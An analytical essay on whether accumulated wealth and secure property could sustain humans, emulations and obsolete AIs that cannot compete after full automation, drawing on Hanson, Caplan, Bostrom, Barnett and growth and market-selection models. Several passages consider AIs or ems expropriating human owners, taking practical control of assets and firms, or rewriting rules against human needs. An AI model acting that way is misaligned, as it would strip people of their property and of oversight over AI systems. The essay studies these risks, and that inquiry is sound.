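# Can Property Rights and Accumulated Wealth Protect Beings That Cannot Compete, Without a Singleton?

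## What does it mean for a being that cannot compete to persist?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether people could keep living off their property once machines work better and more cheaply than they do. The same question applies to any non-competitive being, meaning a person or mind that cannot, or chooses not to, support itself by competing with the most productive agents of its time. Some writers think that secure property, investment returns and stable law would let such beings survive indefinitely. Others expect theft, taxes, new rivals or rising prices to deplete their wealth unless a single strong decision-making order protects them.

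Suppose a retired couple lives in an economy under full automation, meaning that machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. Neither could find work that paid for a week's food. They own shares in a fund that invests in many companies, and the dividends pay for groceries, heating and a doctor. They are rentiers, people who live on income from property or investments. They might live much like comfortable pensioners do now, but only if the companies keep paying dividends, the courts keep recognizing their ownership of the shares, and the dividends keep up with the price of groceries. The couple produces nothing that would give anyone a reason to maintain these conditions.

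### Whose work would not pay

The couple are retired, but they are also biological humans, who under full automation would be in much the same position even at thirty. Other non-competitive beings could work at full capacity but don't want to. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) used the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep consciousness and pursuits they value for their own sake, such as friendship, music or games, even when this makes them less efficient. He was thinking mainly of a future with emulations, which are software minds copied from particular human brains. Some copies would keep their hobbies, while others would drop whatever earns them nothing.

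AI systems could end up in the same position. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, supposed that each generation of AIs will eventually become useless to its successors while still owning what it earned.

Why might a healthy adult earn less than it costs to live? Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, started from a textbook formula for output:

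$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

Here L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is

$$aAL^{a-1}K^b$$

Machines that fully substitute for workers count as labour, so building them raises L. Because a is below 1, the wage then falls unless capital or technology grows enough to offset the increase in labour. If an essential input such as land stays fixed, a and b sum to less than 1, and the wage falls even when capital grows as fast as labour. With illustrative exponents of 0.6 and 0.3, a thousandfold growth in both halves the wage.

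Better technology can outweigh this effect, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He is pessimistic about the period when invention slows near physical limits. In a purely human economy, the wage has a floor because workers who cannot eat die and labour becomes scarce again. Machines remove that floor, because the wage can fall to the cost of powering a machine that does the same job. Barnett guessed that there is a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Wages could fall that low despite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The principle implies that people would have something to sell, but the price might not buy enough food.

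Other models give less bleak results. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, found that as computing power expands, a worker's wage converges to what the computing needed to replace that worker could earn elsewhere. Whether that wage covers subsistence depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how labour income can survive even as the set of tasks that need a human shrinks towards nothing, provided that machines make the remaining human work productive enough or capital accumulates fast enough. So a fall in wages below subsistence looks like a serious possibility but is far from settled. If wages stay above subsistence, much of the worry about persistence goes away, at least for people willing to work.

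Minds that prefer leisure may need property to persist. Software minds can copy themselves. Bostrom put their population doubling time at days or less, and he expected unrestricted copying to push average income down towards subsistence. If the going wage just covers the hardware of a mind that works without pause, a mind that spends half its hours on music earns half the cost of its hardware and needs property to cover the rest.

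### Property, and who enforces it

Property consists of a claim to a thing and someone who enforces the claim. The enforcer need not be a state. A 2006 Econlib post, *law is there to make disputants shut up…*, repeats an example in which a diner in a crowded cafeteria leaves a book bag on a seat, goes to get food and expects to find the seat free. The other diners uphold the claim even though no legislature wrote a rule about bags.

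A group can also enforce the opposite rule. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers who had to hand their kill over to the band. Skilled hunters who gave too little faced ridicule, then ostracism, and occasionally an ambush. A hunter could hold the meat without owning it. The couple's shares are more exposed than the meat, because a share is only a claim that other people honour.

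One possible enforcer is a singleton. Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton may contain many different agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does.

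Bostrom allowed that a moral code could be a singleton if it spread everywhere and enforced itself. A world in which every powerful agent respects property because all the others do might therefore count as one. By his account, that depends on how much the code prescribes, since it would have to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A bare rule against theft probably prescribes too little, but the boundary is unclear, and some of the disagreement over whether survival needs a singleton may be about what counts as one.

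### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two futures that he regarded as catastrophic. In one, emulations hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules until perhaps nobody conscious remains. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only drudgery. In both, competitors (agents that put nearly all their resources into growth, copying or work) outcompete the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom pointed out that being outcompeted could mean either of two things.

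The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources and die. This is what usually happens when one organism outcompetes another for the same niche, and something similar has happened in human history. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farmers, who got more food from the same area and so had larger populations, displaced foragers over thousands of years. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming.

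Alternatively, the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their shares of the population and of total wealth steadily shrink. Suppose the couple's holdings grow by 3 percent a year after spending, and the economy grows by 5 percent. After a century, the family's holdings are about 19 times as large and the economy is about 130 times as large, so the family's share has fallen to roughly a seventh of what it was. Whether the family has done well depends on whether its absolute wealth or its share of the economy matters.

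Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could in the long run stop competitors from taking their property. He held that even if they could, the outcome would be a disaster, because competitors would consume resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. This second judgement is about how the universe gets used, so the couple might still be all right, and Bostrom granted in a footnote that strict enforcement of property might limit the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents never owned. Some readers would not call this a disaster. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* suggested that anyone who regards AIs as deserving heirs, as children are, should find a gradual and peaceful handover much less troubling. That reply is somewhat persuasive if the heirs have lives worth living, but it does not answer Bostrom's first scenario,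 in which they may have no experiences.

Persistence here means staying alive without having to become a competitor. The foragers who took up farming survived as people but ceased to be foragers. Bostrom noted that some eudaemonic agents might likewise survive a struggle by giving up or suppressing the inclinations that made them eudaemonic. If the couple had themselves rebuilt into tireless workers, two people might still exist, but they would no longer be non-competitive beings.

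### Four levels of persistence

Bostrom's two senses cover dying and shrinking, but many other outcomes are possible. It helps to separate four levels of persistence: bare survival, a comfortable life, a constant share of wealth, and real influence.

Bare survival means that the being's holdings, plus any gifts or state support, cover what it needs to keep running. For the couple that is mainly food, shelter and warmth; for an emulation it is hardware and electricity. This can be grim. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* quotes Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", in a world with anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that they may be unable to afford. The guide considers this unlikely for people who hold some capital, keep most of it safe from theft and do not multiply too fast.

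A comfortable life depends on absolute wealth, or what one's holdings can buy, and may require only a very small share of total wealth. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expected even small amounts of capital to fund a comfortable retirement, because full automation would make the world so much richer. Comfort could even come from other people's wealth. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a case in which American billionaires give 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. After 16 doublings of that wealth, roughly a 70,000-fold increase, the gift would be equivalent to 500,000 dollars for every person on Earth. The essay grants that sufficiently strong AI poses no risk of material want, so its concern is with other risks.

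A constant wealth share is a much harder test, because the holdings must grow as fast as total wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument that they would. The argument is that if AIs do all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has about equally good AI investment advice, then all capital earns the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expected shares to diverge, since some owners save more than others and the rich have access to better investments. They also warned readers not to confuse someone's place in the future wealth distribution with their absolute future budget.

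Real influence is the ability to change what happens, including the rules under which one holds property. Wealth is only one source of it. Trammell and Patel suggested that power may rest on being necessary for production or being able to do enough damage. A vote is another source, as long as governments still count votes.

An argument can hold at one of these levels and fail at the next. For example, Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thought it possible that almost all humans would live in extraordinary abundance while their share of the economy shrank towards zero and practical control passed to the AIs that run the companies. Because these outcomes are compatible, evidence that small investors would live comfortably does not show that they would have much influence.

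The levels are not strictly ordered, though. Millidge expected human political power to outlast human economic power, at least on Earth, so a group could keep some influence after its wealth share had collapsed. Losses at a higher level can also cause losses at lower ones. Robin Hanson, an economist, observed in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that absolute income is what counts for many goods, but that property with a sea view is limited, and richer neighbours can outbid everyone else for it. If the limited good were farmland, a falling wealth share could threaten survival. Beings without influence also keep their comfort only as long as those with influence allow it.

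### How holdings can fail

Holdings can fail in four ways.

- Taking, or expropriation, removes property without adequate payment, whether by force, by law or by fraud.
- Dilution shrinks what an old claim is worth, or the share it represents, as others create new money, shares or firms.
- Rising prices leave the holdings intact and reduce what they buy, which is most dangerous when the scarce goods are food, land and energy.
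- Loss of control leaves the couple with nominal ownership, their names in the register, while managers or AI agents hold effective control and decide in practice what happens to the assets.

How much protection is enough depends heavily on how long it must last. Suppose the couple's line has a constant 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. Its chance of avoiding such a loss is about three in four over a thirty-year retirement, but about 1 in 23,000 over a thousand years. Arrangements that serve ordinary pensioners well could therefore be hopeless for beings that do not age, unless the yearly risk keeps falling or the losses are partial and owners can recover.

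### A short history of the question

Bostrom concluded in his 2004 paper that only a singleton could reliably steer evolution away from the outcomes he feared. Hanson took a different view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), comparing the era of vastly capable robots to a country one might choose to retire in.

Mostly specialists discussed the question until AI progress made it feel closer. Millidge's essay appeared in May 2024, and Barnett's warning about wages followed in January 2025. By October 2025, Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize were arguing that wages would collapse while living standards rose. Trammell and Patel wrote in an essay published on December 29, 2025 that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and among these to the most persistent savers. Within two weeks, Economic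 Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) took up two of their claims, that labour's share of income would go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital was essentially the only remedy.

A parallel debate concerned whether AIs should own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposed letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that humans and AIs would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. Assadi told AXRP that their proposal assumes AIs will still want to hire humans, for instance to maintain data centres. His own version (last edited January 2026) drops that assumption and lets humans live entirely on income from what they own, as the couple does.

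## Why might property and stable law be enough?

Retired people already live among younger, stronger and more productive neighbours who could rob them but mostly don't. Hanson has argued for years that all of humanity could retire in a similar way. He makes the most detailed version of the optimistic case and has been fairly open about where it might fail.

### Choosing a country to retire in

When Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like to live with, most wanted weak ones that were low in status, short-lived and easy to kill. In a 2009 essay, he argued that this was a mistake by asking readers to imagine having to leave their own country and pick another. Few people would look for a place with stupid and sickly inhabitants, or choose by a survey of national values. Someone of working age would want a country that pays for their skills, sells good things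 cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check. A retiree can largely ignore the job market, but still wants pleasant company, low prices and safety.

Hanson thought that humans should choose robots as workers would while robots are not vastly more capable than people, and as retirees would once they are. Humans would then have few skills to sell, so they would mostly need robots that respect their property. The robots could want almost anything, provided they got it by trade. His one condition was that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use towards humans.

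The comparison makes humanity's position look safer than it is in one way, because a person who retires abroad can usually go home if the new country turns hostile, and a retired species could not. On the other hand, humans can help write the laws of the world they will retire in, which emigrants rarely can.

### A retirement beside the em economy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied this idea to a world in which emulations, or ems, arrive before other machines can replace people. Ems multiply into the trillions, wages collapse, and all humans have to retire. But humans originally owned everything from which the em economy grew, so as a group they could still hold a great deal of land, stocks, bonds and patents. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and humans live comfortably across most of the remaining Earth. Ems could easily buy that land too, but Hanson doubted they would bother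 as long as their cities had energy, raw materials and cooling.

He expected this economy to double every month or so, whereas today's takes about 15 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, he explained that the time it takes to raise humans limits growth now, but factories could make em workers as fast as they make other equipment. He therefore based his estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the historical trend in growth rates.

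An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. If the retired couple's fund started at 200,000 dollars and grew at the same rate, it would reach about 800 million dollars in that year. Hanson expected human wealth to grow fast, but more slowly than total wealth, so humans' share would fall. If the couple's fund doubled only every two months, it would still reach about 13 million dollars, though their share of the economy would fall to one sixty-fourth of its starting level.

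Ems would also experience far more time per calendar year than humans do. An em is software that can run on many processors at once, so it thinks faster if someone pays for more of them. Hanson's best guess was that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human. While the couple slept for eight hours, such an em would experience eleven months. He thought the whole em era might last only a year or two, but in that time ems could live through as many years as separate us from ancient Rome. Growth would seem slow to them, because an economy that doubled every month would double only once every 83 em years, or roughly once in a working life.

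Hanson argued that this difference in speed gives humans some allies. After a subjective century or two, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and the em can retire cheaply by running at a slower speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em that slows from a thousand times human speed to human speed cuts its costs by about 99.9 percent. It then experiences time at the same rate as humans. A revolution that is a thousand subjective years away for a working em is one year away for a retired em and for the couple. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) therefore expects retired ems to help humans promote stability.

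In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson described giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their belongings. He thinks self-interest matters too. In *The Age of Em*, he argued that robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial order that everyone relies on. He conceded, though, that today's workers expect to grow old, while ems do not expect to become human. A commenter on his account of the talk noted that robots would have a clear characteristic to coordinate around if they wanted to turn on humans. Ems could protect their own retirees and exclude people, in which case the alliance would do little to protect humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advised making humans and robots harder to separate by having them live intermingled and use the same institutions to settle disputes.

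### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the optimistic case has five premises.

1. The non-competitive beings start with substantial assets.
2. Those assets grow about as fast as the economy.
3. Competitors use the same law among themselves as they use towards the owners.
4. The cost of living is small beside the holdings.
5. The institutions that enforce all this stay stable.

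If all five premises hold, the owners can live on their property for as long as the institutions last. The level of persistence determines how strong each premise must be.

| Premise | Bare survival | Comfortable life | Constant share of wealth | Real influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assets | Enough, with gifts or insurance, to pay for necessities | Enough to absorb bad luck as well | Any amount, since even a tiny share can stay constant | Enough to sway firms or governments, alone or jointly |
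| Growth | Income keeps up with the price of necessities | Income keeps up with the price of comforts too | Holdings, after spending, grow as fast as total wealth | Much the same, unless votes or allies make up for a falling share |
| Shared law | No killing and no seizure of what keeps the owner alive | Courts also enforce dividends, rents and pensions | Law also prevents dilution and taxes aimed at passive owners | Owners' votes and instructions take effect in practice |
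| Cost of living | Necessities cost less than the holdings yield | Housing, medicine and leisure fit within the yield | Spending is close to zero, or returns exceed growth by enough to cover it | Money remains to spend on causes, firms or politics |
| Stability | No total loss without rescue | Losses are rare and partial | Losses do not hit owners harder than competitors | Political rights last as long as property does |

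Humanity as a whole satisfies the premise about starting assets, but many individuals do not. Hanson warned that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2016), he said the em transition might take only five years once it began. He wanted people to acquire assets or insurance beforehand, without waiting for clear signs. He also thought modest savings might go a long way, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. But the other four premises do not help a worker who has no savings when wages collapse.

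Hanson claims that asset values should double about as fast as the economy. This is plausible for assets on average, but it applies less well to any one house or fund, and it doesn't account for what the owners spend. These limits may not matter much for survival or comfort.

Hanson put much of his effort into the premise about shared law. He did not expect later generations to be kind. *Chalmers Reply #2*, his response to the philosopher David Chalmers, recommends strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for later years and pay younger ones to stay loyal to them. If courts enforce these contracts simply and consistently for long enough, breaking them would put other contracts in doubt, so descendants would hesitate to break them. Chalmers had described an ideal in which designers prove that AI systems, and any systems they go on to build,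 will keep benign values. Hanson thought contracts were a far easier and safer route, though he agreed they might not work in every scenario.

A law that treats everyone equally can still harm beings with unusual needs. A commenter on Hanson's reply imagined AIs for which oxygen is a pollutant that corrodes metal and feeds fires. They vote to remove it from the atmosphere, subsidise oxygen for the humans alive at the time, and charge everyone born later the market rate. Nobody in this scenario steals a share or breaks a contract. So for owners to survive, the law must either protect what they physically depend on or leave them rich enough to buy it.

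The premise about the cost of living looks like the easiest one to grant in Hanson's scenario. His ems live in virtual reality and spend their money on computer hardware, energy and cooling, so they compete with humans for only some goods. The premise would be harder to grant in an economy of robots that wanted farmland.

### Centuries of risk in a single year

Hanson saw instability in the em civilisation, such as wars or revolutions, as the main long-run risk to humans. He did not claim that ems would be especially peaceful. He thought their poverty makes war more likely, their age makes it less likely, and their big cities lead to fewer small wars but more big ones.

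Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thought that this undermined the whole picture. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he supposed that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. If n generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that it happens within the year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

Caplan put the annual risk at around 40 percent, which corresponds to about a hundred generations a year. That is on the high side for ems running at a thousand times human speed. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there are 40 a year and the annual risk is 18 percent. If it lasts as long as a century-long career, there are ten a year and the risk is 5 percent. Even at 5 percent a year, the couple would have only slightly better than a one-in-five chance of getting through a thirty-year retirement.

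Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would follow the em era. He did not dispute the compounding. Caplan answered that his own argument implied humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the em era, and asked what was wrong with it.

The weakest part of Caplan's argument is the 0.5 percent, which he assumed for illustration. It is also unclear whether danger builds up in em time. Plots and political quarrels could develop as fast as ems think, but moving weapons and materials takes calendar time. Still, the calculation shows how stable the legal order might have to be. If danger does build up in em time, a risk of 1 percent per calendar year means about one expropriation every 100,000 em years, and states have existed for only about 5,000 years. A legal order could be very durable by human standards and still not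 protect the couple for a calendar decade.

Caplan's worry applies only to human-like machines. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicted that AIs with robot-like psychology would leave humans in charge of business and politics. He thought human-like ems would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations and notice that a vastly outnumbered group of idle rentiers owned most of the wealth. Hanson argued instead that ems' resemblance to people would let them fit into existing firms, cities and courts, making the institutions that protect property more likely to carry over. Both effects seem plausible, and neither economist showed which would be larger.

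### Plenty for owners

Caplan and Hanson were much closer on living standards. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reported that they had reached near-complete agreement in conversation, but he objected to how Hanson described it. Hanson's summary was that the tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of our descendants live near subsistence. Caplan preferred to say that humans will live well and machines will earn only enough to subsist. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who expected growing populations to become richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to sink to subsistence.

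Hanson and Caplan make the same forecast but differ over whom to count. Hanson includes ems among our descendants, so his average living standard is low, whereas Caplan doubts that simulated minds are conscious. They agreed that wages would collapse for everyone, and that biological humans would escape poverty because they own land, capital and robots as well as their own labour. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* corrected this, rightly it seems, by saying that owners of capital would have plenty and workers would live at subsistence. Being human would not protect anyone in this model, since a person who owned nothing would be as poor as the robots, while an em with a large portfolio would live well.

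Caplan also objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginal. In his first criticism of the book on Econlib (2016), he called this a bizarre use of the word for people enjoying a comfortable retirement on their investments. He later compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't assemble cars and need no sympathy for it. This comparison implies influence as well as comfort, since majority shareholders can replace the board. Hanson granted only that humans might own most of the em world for a while, and so direct how its spare resources were spent. He expected their share to fall, which might leave them comfortable but without real influence.

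Caplan rejected the monthly doubling because he thought zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow growth long before then. The retirement argument can still hold, because the couple need their holdings to grow faster than their bills, not 4,096-fold. But slower growth would expose them to more risk per doubling. If ems thought a thousand times faster than humans while the economy still took 15 years to double, 15,000 em years would pass before the couple's wealth doubled.

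### Obsolete but comfortable

Hanson wrote in 2016 that ordinary AI might need two to four centuries to match humans at most jobs, which is why he expected ems to come first. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied, so the case in which AIs replace people directly now matters more. Hanson thought this case would be more jarring, and that existing social arrangements would be more likely to be replaced wholesale.

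Matthew Barnett expects biological humans to become economically obsolete, and artificial minds and cognitively enhanced humans to gain most of the wealth, political influence and social power. He thinks this will most likely happen without mass killing, and slowly enough for people to secure a comfortable retirement or join the AIs by uploading their minds. When he says that humans will go on trading with AIs, he means that they will trade as pensioners do, exchanging property and state benefits for goods.

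Barnett would not call a future "peaceful" if AIs stole humanity's wealth and left people destitute, or heated the atmosphere until humans died. The word still allows for humans losing nearly all of their relative standing. So he is defending human survival and comfort, and he openly gives up on humans keeping a constant share of wealth or most of their influence. He also expects fundamental legal reforms as the system absorbs non-human minds. That is probably more realistic than assuming today's law continues, but it makes the premise of stable law harder to state, because property has to survive repeated reforms over which its human owners have less and less say.

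Barnett's historical model is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many individuals prospered because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense and some of them invested in industry. One commenter replied that aristocrats declined as a class because other people earned wages, whereas AIs would probably earn no more than subsistence wages and humans would start with all the wealth. If that is right, the human share of wealth might fall more slowly than Barnett expects.

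Barnett and colleagues called a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. They calculated that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could close the gap in Social Security, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than 150,000 dollars a year. They acknowledged that people who own almost nothing might starve, but considered the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, where welfare spending has grown along with income. Their version therefore depends less on private property than Hanson's does and more on governments continuing to provide welfare.

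They compared the result to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can draw minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. The example shows that a small group can live very well on the work of a much larger one. But the Qatari state answers to its citizens and decides which migrants may stay. Barnett himself does not expect humans to keep that kind of control over AIs.

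## Does wealth that is partly spent keep pace with wealth that is fully reinvested?

Retirees must spend some of their wealth to live, whereas a trust, or an AI whose only goal is growth, can reinvest everything. The wealth gap between them would widen even if courts enforced property rights perfectly and every investor earned the same return.

### Spending a fraction of wealth

Let W be an owner's wealth, r the yearly return after wear and tear, s the fraction of wealth the owner spends each year, and x the fraction that goes on taxes and fees. If returns compound continuously, wealth after t years is

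$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{(r-s-x)t}$$

An owner who spends nothing, but faces the same return, taxes and fees, grows at r − x. Dividing one owner's wealth by the other's shows that their starting ratio shrinks by the factor

$$e^{-st}$$

With a return of 30 percent a year and no taxes or fees, an owner who spends 3 percent of her wealth annually is about 500 billion times richer after a century. An owner who reinvests everything is about 11 trillion times richer, so the ratio of her wealth to his falls to 5 percent of its starting value. At a return of 5 percent, she would be only seven times richer, but the ratio would fall by the same amount, because r does not appear in the second formula.

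Owners who spend part of their wealth lose share of the whole economy only if others spend a smaller fraction. If everyone spent 3 percent a year, nobody's share would change. But even a small group that reinvested everything would eventually own most of the wealth. If that group began with 1 percent of all wealth and everyone else spent 3 percent a year, it would own half after about 150 years and about 99 percent after 300.

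Taxes and fees change relative wealth only if some owners pay more than others. If a retiree pays an adviser 1 percent of her wealth a year while her competitors manage their own money for free, the ratio of her wealth to theirs falls to 37 percent of its starting value in a century, even if she spends nothing else.

### Spending a fixed amount

Someone who became 500 billion times richer would probably not spend 500 billion times as much. Suppose instead that an owner spends a fixed sum C each year, again with no taxes or fees. Wealth then changes by rW − C a year, which gives

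$$W(t) = \frac{C}{r} + \left(W(0) - \frac{C}{r}\right)e^{rt}$$

The amount C/r is the fortune whose return exactly covers the spending. An owner who starts above it grows richer without limit, and one who starts below it eventually runs out. For an owner who starts above it, wealth relative to a full reinvestor's settles at this fraction of the starting ratio:

$$1 - \frac{C}{rW(0)}$$

Suppose a retired couple has $1 million and spends $50,000 a year. At a 30 percent return, about $167,000 would cover their spending forever. They can fully reinvest the other $833,000, so their wealth relative to someone who reinvests everything never falls below about 83 percent of its initial level. At 5 percent, their spending takes the entire return, so their wealth stays constant while full reinvestors' wealth grows. At 4 percent, they run out of money in about 40 years.

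The first few years matter most. A neighbour who also spends 50,000 dollars a year but starts with 150,000 goes broke in under eight years, even with 30 percent annual returns. After ten years, the couple have about 17 million dollars and spend only 0.3 percent of it a year. They could then survive a collapse in returns that would have ruined them at the start.

Their bills may not stay at 50,000 dollars, since prices could rise or they could develop expensive tastes. If their spending grows at a yearly rate g, they need a starting fortune of C/(r − g) to cover it. With a 30 percent return and spending that grows by 20 percent a year, they need 500,000 of their million dollars for this and keep half of their relative position. If spending grows by 25 percent a year, they need the full million. Their wealth then also grows by 25 percent a year, so they fall behind as fast as someone who always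 spends 5 percent of her wealth. If spending grows any faster than that, they eventually go broke, even though their investments still earn 30 percent.

### The most patient household

So far we have treated spending as a habit, but economists usually derive it from a person's patience. They measure impatience as the yearly rate at which a person discounts future enjoyment. Someone with a rate of 4 percent tends to save when investments return more than 4 percent and to run down their wealth when investments return less.

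In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would split society into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow. In the model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household consumes exactly its wages.

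Diminishing returns cause this result. Suppose the most patient household discounts the future at 3 percent and the next at 4 percent. While capital is scarce and returns are high, both save. As machines accumulate and the number of workers stays fixed, each new machine adds less, and the return falls. Once it drops below 4 percent, the second household starts selling, while the first keeps buying until the return reaches 3 percent. The first household eventually owns everything, even though the two rates differ by only one percentage point.

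Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, showed that in their model the most patient household owns the entire capital stock after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution. They assumed a fixed number of households that live forever, earn a wage, foresee all future prices and never change in patience, with one household strictly more patient than the rest.

This result can fail when the model's assumptions change. If households decide at intervals instead of continuously, impatient ones may keep some capital indefinitely. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a stream of newcomers who own nothing and find that either the most patient own everything or less patient owners also keep some capital. Public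 debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

Ramsey's improvident class survives on wages, but under full automation a being that could not earn a living wage would have no such income once its wealth ran out. Full automation could also keep returns from falling, however, and the most patient household ends up owning everything only because returns fall. The economist Takashi Hayashi points out that at a constant interest rate, households divide into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. If the return stayed at 30 percent, anyone with a rate of impatience below 30 percent would be in the growing group. That probably includes nearly everyone who owns enough to cover their living expenses. Their shares of total wealth would still depend on how patient they were, but even the less patient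 members of this group would survive.

### Accurate beliefs

Owners also differ in how well they predict the future. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a form of this hypothesis for complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event. Whether a consumer survives in such markets depends only on patience and beliefs.

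In a companion paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, put both into a single survival index for the case where every period is an independent draw:

$$\log \beta - \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here β is the weight a trader gives to the next period's enjoyment compared with this period's, p_k is the true probability of outcome k, and q_k is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct, and positive otherwise. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market vanish, meaning their consumption tends to zero.

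Suppose traders bet on a fair coin each year, and one of them thinks heads has a 60 percent chance. Her error lowers her index by about 0.02, roughly as much as discounting the future by an extra 2 percent a year. If her β is 0.99, a trader with correct beliefs and a β of 0.98 outlasts her. But she outlasts a trader with correct beliefs and a β of 0.96, so enough patience can make up for a mistake.

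Retirees can decline to bet against far better forecasters. Blume and Easley modeled a market where all traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters half as much to them once their wealth has doubled. The price of a bet on heads in a coin toss then equals the wealth-weighted average of everyone's beliefs about the chance of heads. Their equations imply that a trader who adopts the market price as her own belief keeps the same share of wealth whichever way the coin lands. An index fund does this if it can buy everything, including firms that do not exist yet.

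Market selection can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley's economics dictionary entry, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), describes a case in which optimists bid up the price of an asset until rational traders prefer to consume now. The rational traders then die out because they save too little. Newcomers can also make market selection fail, as they do in the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020).

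A further assumption, which matters more for retirees, is that the economy's total resources have an upper bound. Blume and Easley rely on it for their proofs in *The Market Organism*, and they warned that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. Someone whose share of a fixed-size economy tends to zero must eventually starve, but if the economy grows by 30 percent a year, the consumption that share pays for can keep rising even as the share shrinks forever.

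### The Kelly rule

How much risk an owner takes also affects long-run growth. In 1956 John Kelly showed that a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if each bet maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

Suppose that each year an investment has an even chance of doubling or losing 60 percent of its value. Its average gain is 20 percent a year. But over a century with 50 good years and 50 bad ones, an owner who keeps all her wealth in it turns 1 million dollars into about 14 dollars. An owner who keeps a third of her wealth in it, which is the Kelly fraction for this gamble, and the rest in cash ends up with about 25 million.

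According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the people who invest in a roughly Kelly-like way will almost certainly come to own nearly everything, given enough time. If saving rates differ, thrift matters too. In Blume and Easley's dictionary entry, a trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and divides her savings among assets according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth.

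In *Dreamtime Finance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that long-term funds that reinvest most of their gains will come to dominate financial markets unless the world coordinates to block them. He noted that the law does not currently enforce many of the long-term arrangements such funds need, but doubted that this would last in a large, decentralised world. He also expected these funds to push interest rates down. That would hurt new retirees most, because they would need more savings to live on.

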